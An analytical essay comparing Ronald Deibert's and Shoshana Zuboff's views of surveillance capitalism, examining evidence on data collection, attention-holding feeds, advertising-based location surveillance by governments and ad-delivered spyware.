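# Ronald Deibert on surveillance capitalism, compared with Shoshana Zuboff's account

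## Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism and what Deibert took from it

Shoshana Zuboff uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for an economic order in which companies treat human experience as free raw material for predicting and shaping behaviour. Zuboff joined Harvard Business School in 1981 and became one of the first tenured women on its faculty, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's profile *Shoshana Zuboff*. She spent about twenty years studying how computers affected work inside firms before she turned to Google and Facebook. Her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) made the phrase widely known.

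Ronald Deibert is a political scientist at the University of Toronto, where he founded and directs the Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates digital espionage and other abuses of power online. He uses Zuboff's term "surveillance capitalism" for the business behind social media, and he is most concerned with how governments, spyware operators and others who abuse power come to use data gathered for advertising. He appears not to have written a systematic critique of her theory. He states few of his differences from her, and most can be found only by comparing their texts.

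### From a search query to a prediction

Zuboff's theory starts with the records that digital services keep of how people use them. Suppose a runner types "sore knee after runing" into Google, clicks on the third result, and comes back ten seconds later to try the fourth. The runner meant to ask a question, but Google also received the misspelling, the order of the clicks and the quick return. In *Big other*, Zuboff (2015) lists clicks, misspelled words and page views among the traces that companies collect, and notes that technologists call them "data exhaust". She distrusts the label because people are less likely to object when a company takes something regarded as waste.

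Some of this record helps improve the service. When thousands of people make the same spelling mistake and then correct it, software can learn the correction. If a user opens the third result and quickly returns to the search page, that suggests the result was a poor answer. Zuboff (2019), in the journal *New Labor Forum*, calls this the "behavioral value reinvestment cycle" because everything of value in the record returns to users as better search. By her account, Google worked this way until about 2001, and during that time it had a great many users but very little revenue.

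Then the dot-com crash came, and investors pressed the company for money. Until then, advertisers had chosen which search terms their advertisements would appear beside. Google's managers now decided to use the stored logs to work out which advertisements a user was likely to find relevant. The runner's record can therefore also help to estimate whether this person will click on an advertisement for cushioned shoes. Zuboff's term for data about users beyond what a company needs to provide or improve its service is *behavioural surplus*. Her definition is a little misleading because it suggests two separate sets of data. In her own history of Google, the same logs serve both purposes, so whether they are surplus depends on how the company uses them.

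The estimate comes from machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data and uses them to predict, rank or generate. Engineers give the software many past searches, each marked with whether the person clicked on the advertisement. The software adjusts its internal settings until its estimates match those outcomes reasonably well, then applies the settings to new searches. For the runner, it might estimate a four per cent chance of a click on the shoes and a one per cent chance of a click on a knee brace. Zuboff calls such a forecast a *prediction product*. In *Caveat Usor*, a later book chapter, she quotes Facebook's description of a system that had trained more than a million models and was making over six million predictions a second.

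The shoe company pays for the forecast indirectly, by bidding for a place beside the search results in an automatic auction that relies on predictions of who will click. Zuboff calls such arrangements behavioural futures markets, since the customers are betting on what people will do. The runner has no part in the sale. Zuboff sees users as the source of the raw material and rejects the common saying that they are the product. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, and she attributes the rise to behavioural surplus. The figures are consistent with her account but do not prove it, because a search engine gaining users and advertisers would have earned more anyway.

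Customers can include businesses other than advertisers. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, *High tech is watching you* (2019), Zuboff cited breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea that secretly sent usage data to health insurers, who could use it to justify lower payments.

Firms that sell forecasts compete on accuracy, and Zuboff derives the rest of her theory from this competition. More data improves forecasts, so firms first collect more of it, such as more searches from more people. Then they need more varied data, such as the routes, pace and heart rate that the runner's phone can add to the search history. Finally, she argues, firms discover that the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. She calls the methods for doing this "economies of action". One of her examples is a "buy" button that appears on a runner's phone as endorphins rise at the end of a run. Another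 is the mobile game Pokémon Go, which steered players towards restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits.

Up to the sale of predictions, Zuboff's account closely matches what Google's managers have said about their own business. Former chief executive Eric Schmidt recalled realizing that "we were in the auction business". Her further claim that companies move from predicting behaviour to shaping it requires stronger evidence, and her gravest conclusions depend on that claim.

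Those conclusions concern a new form of power, which she calls *instrumentarian*. It works by knowing and modifying behaviour through digital devices, without violence. She contrasts it with totalitarianism, whose rulers used terror and wanted to remake people's souls. A firm with instrumentarian power does not care what the runner believes or why the knee hurts, so long as sensors can record what the runner does and the company can steer that behaviour towards a sale. This power operates through what she calls "Big Other", the network of phones, watches, cars, thermostats and software that records behaviour and acts on it. The name plays on Orwell's Big Brother, though she thinks the comparison with Big Brother leads people to look for the wrong danger.

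### The phrase and its disputed origin

Deibert was using the phrase in print by January 2019. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (Deibert, 2019), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, calls the business model both the "personal-data surveillance economy" and "surveillance capitalism", and cites Zuboff's 2015 paper in a note to the second term. He credits her again in *Reset* (2020), the book of his Massey Lectures, an annual series on Canadian public radio. In its introduction (pages 13 and 14), he writes that the innovations of Google and Facebook gave rise to what Zuboff "has termed" surveillance capitalism. On page 27 he pairs the phrase with his own more descriptive one, as he had in the article, and adds in brackets that the Canada-based sociologist Vincent Mosco actually coined it in 2014.

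Sources disagree about who coined the term "surveillance capitalism." The historian Kenneth Lipartito reports in *Surveillance Capitalism* (2021) that most accounts credit John Bellamy Foster and Robert McChesney, whose 2014 article in the socialist magazine *Monthly Review* was titled *Surveillance Capitalism*. Lipartito also finds the phrase on page 10 of Mosco's *To the cloud* (2014), a critical study of cloud computing. The Harvard Gazette credits Zuboff with coining the term in 2014, while *Monthly Review*'s editors complain in the June 2018 issue that she took it up in 2015 without crediting the magazine.

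Monthly Review's website dates its July-August 2014 issue to 1 July. The *Recent Articles* page of Shoshana Zuboff's website lists a newspaper essay "Against the Surveillance Capitalism" of big data, dated 15 September 2014. So she was using the phrase before 2015, contrary to the editors, but on this evidence she was not the first to publish it. Deibert may be right about Mosco, but the library record for Mosco's book gives a year and no month, so it can't confirm this. The order of publication also wouldn't show who first thought of the phrase, or whether any of these writers got it from another.

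The older uses also differ in meaning. Foster and McChesney traced a joint history of advertising and the American military from the 1950s onwards to show how far corporations and security agencies had come to depend on each other. Mosco, in Litwin Books' *Interview with Vincent Mosco about his new book*, spoke of "surveillance capitalism and the surveillance state" together. Zuboff narrowed the term to companies that turn behaviour into revenue, and the *Monthly Review* editors object that she thereby largely sidestepped the military side. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Aziz Huq similarly complain in *Economies of Surveillance*, a review of her book, that she gives too little attention to the permeable boundary between state and corporate interests. The objection needs some qualification, because Zuboff does say that American intelligence agencies nurtured commercial surveillance after the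 attacks of 11 September 2001, though she treats the state mainly as something that helped the industry grow. Deibert's interest in what governments do with the industry's data brings him closer to the 2014 meaning, although he cites neither Foster nor McChesney in the article or in the introduction to *Reset*.

### What Deibert borrowed and what he left

Deibert took much less than the whole theory. Neither the article nor the introduction to *Reset* uses the terms behavioural surplus, prediction product or instrumentarian power, and "Big Other" appears in them only in the title of the Zuboff paper he cites. In that paper, which contains an early version of her vocabulary, Zuboff wrote of "surveillance assets" and used "Big Other" for both the apparatus and the power it produces. She later distinguished the two.

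Deibert did keep Zuboff's picture of users as a source of supply. In *Reset* he writes that people have become the platforms' "raw material", and compares them to unwitting livestock on data farms. He also shares her view that the companies' appetite for data has no natural limit. These resemblances do not prove that he took each idea from her. Both cite the media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan for the idea of "infrastructural imperialism", for example, and by 2019 many writers were describing the industry in similar terms.

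Deibert's definition conflicts with Zuboff's on whether users take part in an exchange. In the 2019 article he describes a "fairly simple transaction" in which consumers get services, mostly free, while companies monitor them to tailor advertisements. Zuboff argues that the company's exchange is with its business customers, not its users, who are subject to one-way extraction. Deibert does not remark on the difference, and he may simply have wanted a short description for readers of a political science journal. But the difference matters because someone who sees a bargain will ask whether its terms are fair and whether users understood them, whereas Zuboff questions the company's right to the data in the first place.

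### Media ecology and the Citizen Lab

Deibert's approach also draws on media ecology, a tradition that began with the University of Toronto scholars Harold Innis and Marshall McLuhan. He used it in his doctoral research on how changes in communication have altered world order. Media ecologists hold that the material properties of a medium affect what people communicate with it and which institutions prosper. Deibert's main example in *Reset* is Innis's account of the medieval Church. When the spread of Islam cut off papyrus exports to Europe, scribes turned to parchment, which farming communities could produce locally and which lasted well in large bound books. Parchment therefore suited scattered monasteries with small libraries of scripture. The old papyrus rolls also needed copying, and the copyists favoured Christian texts over pagan ones. Printing later helped break the Church's authority,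 although Gutenberg had seen the Church as an important client.

Deibert takes two lessons from this history. The first is that technologies have effects their designers never intended. The second is that a medium works more like an environment than a cause, in that some practices thrive in it and others wither. On this view, Facebook provided good conditions for disinformation but did not invent it. He also warns that theories that explain a society by a single cause are almost always wrong.

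Zuboff's emphasis differs from Deibert's, though he does not aim the warning at her. "The economic orientation is the puppet master; technology is the puppet," she writes. When Schmidt said in 2009 that search engines retain information for some time, she answered that surveillance capitalism retains it, not search engines. Deibert gives more weight to the technology itself. He points to Signalling System No. 7, a set of rules that engineers developed in 1975 to route telephone calls and that spies and others now exploit to locate smartphones. Advertising businesses did not create that weakness, and abolishing surveillance capitalism would not fix it. For this reason he writes about the "communications ecosystem", of which social media are only one part.

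The Citizen Lab, which Deibert founded in 2001, grew out of the same interest in what lies beneath the screen. He modelled it on arms control, as he explained in the Munk School's *In Conversation with Ron Deibert* (2020). As a graduate student he had done contract work for a Canadian government unit that studied how to combine satellite images, underwater sensors and seismic monitors to catch states cheating on weapons agreements. He thought researchers could expose abuses of power in telecommunications in a similar way. The Lab's staff scan networks, take software apart to see how it works, and do legal and policy research. He considers its investigations of targeted espionage its greatest achievement, from the *Tracking GhostNet* report of 2009 to its reports on Saudi spying against dissidents, including some close to the murdered journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

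This gives him a different kind of evidence from Zuboff's. Her 2015 paper is chiefly a close reading of two articles by Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, from which she works out the logic of the business. The Lab's researchers look for traces of particular operations against particular people. Their findings are better at showing that an abuse took place than at explaining an economic order, and Deibert relies on others for the economics. He acknowledges that *Reset* combines the research and reporting of many people more than it puts forward "a single original argument".

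He arranges that material as four "painful truths": that social media run on the surveillance of personal data, that their designers exploit human psychology to hold attention and so favour extreme content, that digital technology has greatly extended the means of abusing power, and that the whole system does growing damage to the natural environment. The 2019 article had only three, and *Reset* added the environmental one. Deibert associates the first with Zuboff. The fourth owes more to Innis, whose attention to materials led Deibert to study the internet's physical infrastructure. It also addresses a subject that Evgeny Morozov, one of Zuboff's sharpest critics, accused her of neglecting. In Lipartito's summary of Morozov's 2019 complaint, she dwelt on the loss of the self while poorly paid workers were still assembling the phones and children were still mining the cobalt.

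## How companies collect data and hold attention, and how far this controls people

Deibert's first two painful truths describe the same business, in which companies earn money from what they know about users. They therefore collect as much data as they can, and they can collect more when people spend longer on their services. Zuboff would accept nearly all of this. Their texts differ on whether users have struck a bargain with the companies and on what the companies sell, though Deibert does not present either difference as a disagreement with her. A harder question for both is how much control the business gives companies over people.

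### What companies collect

In his 2019 article, Deibert describes a layered industry. Users deal with frontline companies such as Facebook and Google. Behind these, analytics firms turn the harvested data into intelligence to sell to advertisers and others. Further back, suppliers provide the analytics firms with algorithms, software and techniques, and other businesses provide the equipment and electricity. Most users hear of the hidden firms only after a hack or a scandal, such as the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the Facebook data of millions of people.

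Phone apps collect data in a similarly half-hidden way. A brain-teaser game, for example, can give its maker access to the player's contacts, pictures and location. Deibert writes that apps "give themselves permission" to reach such things, which is a little unfair, since the survey he cites concerns permissions that apps request from users. In 2014 the Pew Research Center counted 235 kinds of permission that Android apps could request, but the average app requested five. Deibert also gives examples from Facebook's patents, which show ideas the company had but not whether it built them. One patent describes a way to predict events such as a graduation or a birth from card payments and locations, and another describes a way to identify a camera by tiny scratches on its lens.

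His airline example is stronger because an airline's main business has nothing to do with data. Passengers download the app to book flights, check in and carry boarding passes, and the airline learns about their habits. According to its privacy policy, Air Canada uses such information to recommend products suited to the customer's "interests and needs". Loyalty schemes also record spending and movements, and the airline has links with hotel chains and taxi companies that collect their own data. In *Reset*, Deibert adds the example of the drone maker DJI, whose apps send flight details to DJI's servers and to advertising firms.

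Airlines still make most of their money by selling seats, and Deibert claims only that they have also become data-gathering firms. Zuboff goes further and calls surveillance capitalism the dominant form of capitalism. A New Left Review essay on her work objects that Google and Facebook earn almost everything from advertising, which other companies pay for out of their own revenue. This dependence limits how far Google and Facebook can drive the rest of the economy.

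### Whether users have made a bargain

Deibert calls the exchange of free services for monitoring a "fairly simple transaction", and says people accept it "willingly, if not altogether wittingly". His best evidence that people don't fully know what they are accepting is an offer of $1,000 that a software firm once put at the very end of its terms of service. After four months and 3,000 downloads, one person had claimed the money.

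Deibert's own account also gives reason to doubt that users are willing. Teenagers say that they can't leave Facebook without becoming outcasts, and some organizations offer social media as the easiest way to reach their services. He later put the point more harshly in *Reset*. *Rebooting Democracy*, Diamond's (2021) review of the book, quotes him as saying that terms-of-service agreements have come to "trivialize" consent.

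Deibert sees data collection as a poor bargain, while Zuboff sees it as dispossession. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, Zuboff (2022) writes of "secret massive-scale extraction", and people cannot agree to collection they don't know about. But the term "dispossession" is also imperfect, because someone who loses land can no longer farm it, whereas a runner whose phone reports a route to an advertising company has still run the route. The *New Left Review* essay makes this objection and adds that the runner never possessed the company's record, although the runner does lose some control over what strangers know.

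Neither "transaction" nor Zuboff's one-way extraction describes the whole business, as one of Deibert's own examples shows. Facebook had data-sharing deals with at least sixty makers of phones and other devices. A *New York Times* journalist installed an app from one of these companies and found that it could collect identifying details of hundreds of his Facebook friends and nearly 300,000 of their friends. The journalist had accepted some terms and received an app, but the 300,000 had no part in that exchange. "Transaction" therefore fits the account holder fairly well, while Zuboff's description better fits what happens to everyone else whose data the account exposes.

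### What advertisers buy

Deibert writes that social media companies make money by selling "access to customer data" to outside developers, apps and other services. Zuboff says they sell predictions, which is a more accurate description of the central business of Google and Facebook.

Suppose a shoe company wants to reach runners in Toronto. It gives Facebook an advertisement, a budget and a description of the audience. Facebook uses the data it holds to estimate how likely each eligible person is to respond, then uses the estimates in an auction that decides who sees the advertisement. The shoe company gets a report of how many people saw the advertisement and how many clicked, but it does not get their names or histories. Facebook has good reason not to hand these over, because a customer who had them would need Facebook less.

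Even so, "selling predictions" is a loose description. The shoe company pays for a place on someone's screen, or for a click. The platform uses the forecast to help decide whose screen, but never gives the forecast to the company. The *New Left Review* essay suggests that the older idea of companies competing for scarce attention may explain the business better, and this seems right for advertising on the large platforms.

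Deibert's phrase fits the parts of the industry where apps pass data to other firms and brokers buy and resell it. Whether it fits the device makers is less clear, because the deals he describes show Facebook sharing data but not that anyone paid for it. The phrase would mislead a reader about how Facebook earns most of its money, but it draws attention to the copies of data that leave the platform, which matter most to his argument about governments.

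### How a service holds attention

Deibert explains the industry's hold on users mainly through the work of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how rewards and punishments shape behaviour. Unpredictable rewards are especially good at keeping an animal or a person at a task. Someone who posts a holiday photograph may find two "likes" at the first check, none at the second and eleven at the third, and keeps checking because any check might bring more. Designers call this a "compulsion loop", and Deibert says it is especially common in online games. When users' attention drifts, apps draw them back with a red dot on the icon, a bell or a vibration.

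Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said that its designers meant the "like" button to give users "a little dopamine hit". Dopamine is a brain chemical involved in wanting and seeking. His statement is good evidence of what the designers intended, but weaker evidence of how the button affected users' brains.

The longer people use a service, the more data it produces, because the company can record every scroll, pause and reply. For example, a game's maker learns more about a player's phone, interests and movements as the player keeps returning, and can use this to make the game harder to leave. Longer use also lets a company show more advertisements, so it would want to hold attention even if it had already learned everything useful about its users.

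Deibert argues that the same commercial aim favours extreme content. If a city closes a road, one resident might post a map of the detour while another accuses the mayor of taking bribes from the builders. The map is more useful, but the accusation draws forty angry comments. Software that ranks posts by predicted response will place the next accusation higher, where more people will see it, and people who want an audience will learn to post accusations. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants outrage. Deibert concludes that such systems promote inaccurate and radical material whether or not malicious groups are trying to spread it.

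Zuboff, who studied with Skinner at Harvard, also draws on him, and presents him as the thinker who foresaw instrumentarian power. Deibert uses him to explain why people find it hard to put down a phone, which is a smaller claim and easier to support.

### Two pieces of evidence that shrink on inspection

Deibert and Zuboff both emphasize an experiment that Facebook ran on its users in January 2012. Deibert writes that it "modified the emotions of more than 689,000 users" and that the manipulation worked. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). For one week, Facebook withheld some of friends' positive posts from one group's feeds and some of their negative posts from another's. The figure of about 689,000 also includes comparison groups, whose feeds lost posts at random.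 The researchers used software to count emotional words in what users wrote.

In the Facebook experiment, people who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in every thousand. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of what statisticians conventionally call a small effect. The experiment measured words, not feelings, so some users may have written less cheerfully just because their friends seemed gloomy. Running it without people's consent was seriously wrong whatever the result, but the result is poor evidence that Facebook could control anyone's mood.

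Deibert's claim about oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, is weaker still. He writes that ten minutes on social media can raise its level by "as much as 13 percent", and cites Buffer's *The Psychology of Social Media*, a marketing company's blog post that gives the figure without naming a study. The number matches one in *Learn to Love by Tweeting Madly*, a magazine article by the journalist Adam Penenberg (2010) that Deibert cites in the preceding note. The economist Paul Zak had a nurse take Penenberg's blood before and after ten minutes on Twitter, and found that Penenberg's oxytocin had risen 13.2 per cent.

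So the experiment measured only one person. CBS News' *Tweet Love* also describes Penenberg as the person tested. The phrase "as much as" makes his single reading sound like the top of a range. He knew what the experiment was for, and he had no comparison session in which he spent ten minutes doing something else. Blood levels of oxytocin are also an uncertain guide to trust or affection.

Deibert also cites a study in which students in ten countries tried to go a day without social media and mostly failed, though the wording he quotes is "without media", which covers more than social media.

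### What larger experiments have found

Better evidence on feeds arrived after Deibert and Zuboff had written their main accounts. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American election. For three months, they showed some users, chosen at random, the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

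People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms, which strongly supports the claim that ranking holds attention. Without the ranking, Facebook users saw less uncivil material, as Deibert would expect, but users of both platforms saw more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers found no significant change in political polarization or knowledge. Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranking in the study may have been milder than normal.

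In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid a randomly chosen part of each group to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. Deactivation reduced political participation, mostly online, but had close to zero effect on polarization and turnout. A 2025 paper on the same experiments reported slightly better emotional states among those who left, by 0.06 for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram on the scale used above. Neuroscience News reported in 2023 on a smaller trial, with 230 participants, in which students who limited themselves to 30 minutes of social media a day had significantly less anxiety and depression after two weeks. The participants knew they were cutting back, which could have affected how they said they felt.

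Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects on political attitudes. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 users to a ranked or a newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the ranking on made opinions on several issues more conservative, but switching it off did not move them back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was switched off.

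Companies can therefore change what people see and how long they stay, and over several weeks they can sometimes shift people's opinions a little. None of these experiments found anything close to control over people. They also cannot show how fifteen years of such feeds have affected a society, because a person who leaves Facebook for six weeks still lives among people who use it.

### The objection that Zuboff believes the sales pitch

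*How to destroy surveillance capitalism* (2020), by the novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow, accuses Zuboff of taking the industry at its word. Doctorow argues that critics rightly distrust what these companies say about themselves, but believe what they tell advertisers about their power to persuade. High sales don't prove that the product works, because advertisers may share a delusion or have no alternative.

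Doctorow argues that most of what looks like persuasion has a simpler explanation. A company that shows nappy advertisements to new parents has found people who already want nappies. A lender that aims a fraudulent loan at desperate people is lying to them, which is an old technique, though the lender can now find such people more easily. Google handles over 86 per cent of web searches, so if it put a wrong length for the Brooklyn Bridge at the top of its results, many people would believe it because they looked nowhere else. Doctorow attributes the industry's power to monopoly rather than to what he calls a "mind-control ray" in a summary published by Boing Boing (2020). According to EFF (2020), he told a Norwegian audience that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.

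The charge is partly fair. To show the scale of Facebook's forecasting, Zuboff quotes the company's own count of predictions, which doesn't show how many were right. But "mind control" misstates her theory, because instrumentarian power shapes behaviour rather than belief. Pokémon Go, for example, brought players to shops that had paid for this. Experiments on political attitudes therefore test only part of her claim.

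Zuboff's best defence is that a tiny effect on each person can matter when a company reaches enough people. Robert Bond and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, tested a Facebook message that showed people which of their friends had voted. It raised turnout among those who saw it by about 0.4 percentage points, and the researchers estimated that it produced some 340,000 extra votes, including those from its spread through friends. An effect of that size could decide a close election, especially if a company showed the message only to one side's supporters.

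This reply supports Zuboff's alarm better than it supports her theory. She argues that competition drives firms towards certainty about what people will do, but a method that leaves more than 99 people in 100 behaving as before falls far short of certainty. The *New Left Review* essay describes another limit, which better technology would not remove. Shoppers have only so much money, so a guaranteed sale for one advertiser makes a sale less likely for another, and a platform that serves both has little reason to pay for perfect control. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, thinks that monopoly and surveillance are both to blame. That seems sensible, since a company can do harm with a detailed record of someone's life even if it is bad at selling them things.

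### How exposed Deibert is to the objection

Doctorow's objection, which he does not direct at Deibert, largely doesn't apply to *Reset*. On pages 19 to 21, Deibert writes that controlled experiments can show how digital experiences affect individual thought and behaviour, but that effects on polarization or authoritarianism are much harder to disentangle from other causes. The decline of trust in public institutions, for example, has some causes that go back decades. He therefore treats social media as an environment, in the sense he took from media ecology, rather than as a sole cause. This kind of argument can hold even if Facebook isn't good at persuading anyone, as long as liars are more successful there than they were before.

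Deibert's caution makes his position hard to confirm or refute. He still thinks disinformation is potentially more damaging than it would be without social media, which is a causal claim. Researchers can take a person off social media for six weeks, but they cannot remove social media from the society around that person.

Deibert was less careful in his 2019 article. He calls social media "addiction machines" and says that they "are driving the spread of authoritarian practices", although he also says, more mildly, that they "may be" one of the main reasons for that spread. To link social media to violence, he cites a German finding that attacks on refugees were more common in towns with heavier Facebook use. He reports only that comparison, which shows a correlation and doesn't establish that Facebook use caused the attacks.

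*Reset* keeps some of these claims. Its second chapter is titled "Toxic Addiction Machines", and the warning about causes applies mainly to large social effects. Deibert considers the evidence about individuals firmer, but the oxytocin figure was evidence of that kind.

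## How commercial data reaches governments, and what each author would do about it

Deibert adds to Zuboff's account mainly by considering what happens when parties other than advertisers want the data. In his 2019 article, he calls commercial surveillance an "irresistible proxy for authoritarian control" and asks why a government would build its own surveillance system when companies already run one. He describes authoritarian practices as attempts to control people and escape accountability, and he thinks they can occur under elected governments too.

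A government can order a company to hand over its data, buy data from a broker, or break into the phone that produces it. Buying data depends heavily on the advertising business, while the other two methods depend on it much less, although advertising has recently turned out to help with break-ins too.

### Orders to hand data over

On compelled disclosure, Deibert cites the documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the American National Security Agency, leaked in 2013. He concludes that the information social media companies share with officials had become essential to the agency's "collect it all" approach. The word "share" overstates the companies' cooperation, because they gave up some of the information under legal orders, and the agency and its British partner took more by tapping the links between Google's data centres without Google's knowledge. Deibert's point still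 holds, since in both cases the agencies relied on data the companies had already gathered.

But companies collect some of this data for reasons other than advertising. An email provider that charged a monthly fee would still hold its customers' messages, and a court could still order it to produce them. Apple, one of Deibert's examples, earns most of its money from devices, but in 2018 it moved its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to a government-controlled facility in Guizhou Province to protect its business in China. Deibert says China's 2016 cybersecurity law requires companies to police their networks, censor private chats as well as public posts, and give the authorities user data on demand.

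Deibert's description of China's Social Credit System has proved inaccurate. He wrote that China was working with Alibaba and Tencent on a system that would rank citizens by their purchases, movements and public communications, and use the ranking to restrict their access to jobs, travel and credit. Zuboff and many other Western writers expected something similar in 2019, but China has no single national score. The system consists mostly of official records of whether companies and individuals have obeyed particular laws and court orders. Its best-known penalty bars people from buying plane and high-speed train tickets if they defy a court order to pay a debt. Some cities have scored their residents, usually for small rewards, and Alibaba's affiliate Ant ran a separate commercial score for its own customers. The Chinese state can get a great deal of data from companies, but the Social Credit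 System is a poor example of this.

### From a weather app to an analyst's map

Deibert's argument is strongest where governments buy the data. *Advertising intelligence*, or ADINT, is surveillance that uses data from the online advertising market. The Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) explains how it works.

A free weather app may read a phone's location to provide a forecast. The phone also has an advertising ID, a code that lets companies recognize it in different apps. The location can then reach other companies in two ways. The app may contain a software development kit, ready-made code from another company that sends that company the ID, the time and the coordinates. The app may also fill advertising space through an automatic auction, which takes less than a second and sends a description of the phone, including its location, to firms that might bid. The Citizen Lab puts the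 number of these firms at dozens or hundreds, while Cohen (2025), in *Online Behavioral Ads Fuel the Surveillance Industry*, writes of thousands of advertisers and data brokers. A broker can join the auctions just to collect these descriptions.

The broker combines records from many apps and sells them to a surveillance company, which puts them into a search tool and sells licences to governments. Webloc is one such tool. The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies launched it in 2020, and the American company Penlink now sells it. A 2021 sales proposal to the police of El Salvador offered records from 500 million devices. Other documents describe updates every four to 24 hours and three years of history.

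An analyst can draw a boundary on Webloc's map, such as around a clinic or a demonstration, and get a list of the phones that were inside it. If the analyst selects the nurse's phone, a heat map shows where it is at night and during the day. Those places are probably the nurse's home and hospital, and with them it isn't hard to find a name. The proposal recommended this method and suggested sending "ground forces" to places linked to a suspect. The nurse has accepted the weather app's terms but has never dealt with the broker, Penlink or the police.

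The Citizen Lab's researchers could not establish where Webloc gets its data now. The auction route is well documented for other surveillance companies, but not for Penlink. The 2021 documents show the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, which software inside an app can read but an auction does not reveal. Penlink says its suppliers obtain users' consent through such software and filter out sensitive places. It also says that Webloc holds only locations and device identifiers, whereas the 2021 documents list age, gender and interests.

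Advertisers' location data is often wrong. The Citizen Lab argues that this doesn't matter when an agency is following one known phone, as long as that phone is in the data. But it could matter a lot to someone if a false record places them near a crime.

The data is also easy to get. Nicolas Baudoux, a journalist at the Belgian newspaper *L'Echo*, got two weeks of phone locations from an American broker for free. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk*, he could use them to see where a colleague had been.

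### What governments have bought

In *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression*, Deibert (2026) told a Canadian parliamentary subcommittee that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American deportation agency, was spending much of its budget on surveillance. He listed contracts for spyware, advertising intelligence, facial recognition, tools that extract data from seized phones, and software that combines databases.

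A public contract document confirms that ICE buys advertising intelligence. The agency bought licences for Webloc and for Tangles, a Penlink tool that searches social media, worth up to $2.3 million for the year from September 2025. This supports Deibert's account of the kind of contract involved, but not of the scale. He says ICE was allocated $85 billion, and $2.3 million is less than 0.003 per cent of that. Other contracts would have to make up the "sizable proportion" he describes, and one news report he links to concerns a billion-dollar agreement with the data-analysis company Palantir. Advertising data seems to be cheap, which is worrying because small police forces can afford it too.

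Police in Tucson, Arizona, bought Tangles and Webloc for sex-trafficking investigations. According to an internal report that the Citizen Lab cites, they then used the system on a series of burglaries and cigarette thefts. They looked for phones that had been near several of the crimes, and found an apartment that the phones kept returning to. They also used the system to monitor protests when presidential candidates visited.

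Buying data can also let agencies avoid court oversight. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. American agencies have maintained that they can buy similar records from a broker without one, which critics call an evasion of the constitutional limit on searches. Defendants can't challenge how evidence was obtained if nobody discloses its source. The *Texas Observer* asked 80 public defenders' offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers whether they had seen Tangles mentioned in court records, and none gave an example.

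Outside the United States, El Salvador's police bought Webloc in 2020, and Hungarian domestic intelligence has used it since at least 2022. Mackay (2026), in *Security Agencies Worldwide Found to Use Ad-Based Surveillance System*, adds Austria's interior ministry to the list and reports that a Bloomberg investigation found customers in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Mexico, Singapore, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Many of these countries are democracies, as one would expect from Deibert's argument.

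However, most of this evidence concerns purchases. It doesn't identify any dissidents whom a government tracked with Webloc, and the Citizen Lab says the effects on people under surveillance need further research. Penlink says its customers use its tools to find kidnapped children and fight trafficking. Governments may use the tools in both ways, but the secrecy makes it hard to know how common either use is.

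### Breaking into the phone

Mercenary spyware is phone-hacking software that private companies sell to governments. It exploits flaws in the phone's software and lets its operator see whatever the owner sees, including messages that were encrypted in transit. In his testimony, Deibert returns to the case of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada. Saudi intelligence used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, to follow his conversations with Jamal Khashoggi for months before Khashoggi's murder in 2018.

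None of this required an advertising market. Pegasus would have worked just as well if social media had charged subscriptions from the start. In his 2019 article, Deibert suggests a plausible but loose connection. He says that platforms that encourage trust and sharing make it easier to trick people into opening a malicious link, and that their data-sharing weakens any protection they offer.

The connection became closer in October 2026 with the Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary*, which Deibert co-wrote. It gives the first technical demonstration that someone had used targeted advertisements to infect phones with spyware that needs no click from the victim. The Israeli company Discover-Tech, which presented itself as an ordinary advertising business, ran a platform on which spyware firms could profile millions of users, identify some of them, and send a chosen person an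 advertisement that infected the device. The researchers found with high confidence that the targets included devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera and that the spyware came from a company called Candiru.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack* that Discover-Tech bid on 3.77 billion advertising spaces in four months. Google had seen the same tactic elsewhere. A statement quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that several hundred accounts have been allegedly targeted by Predator* describes customers of another spyware company, Intellexa, using malicious advertisements to single out users and redirect them to servers that attacked their phones.

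Even in these cases, the spyware must exploit a software flaw, and its makers can deliver it in other ways. Advertising gives them a convenient way to find one person's phone among millions and show something on it.

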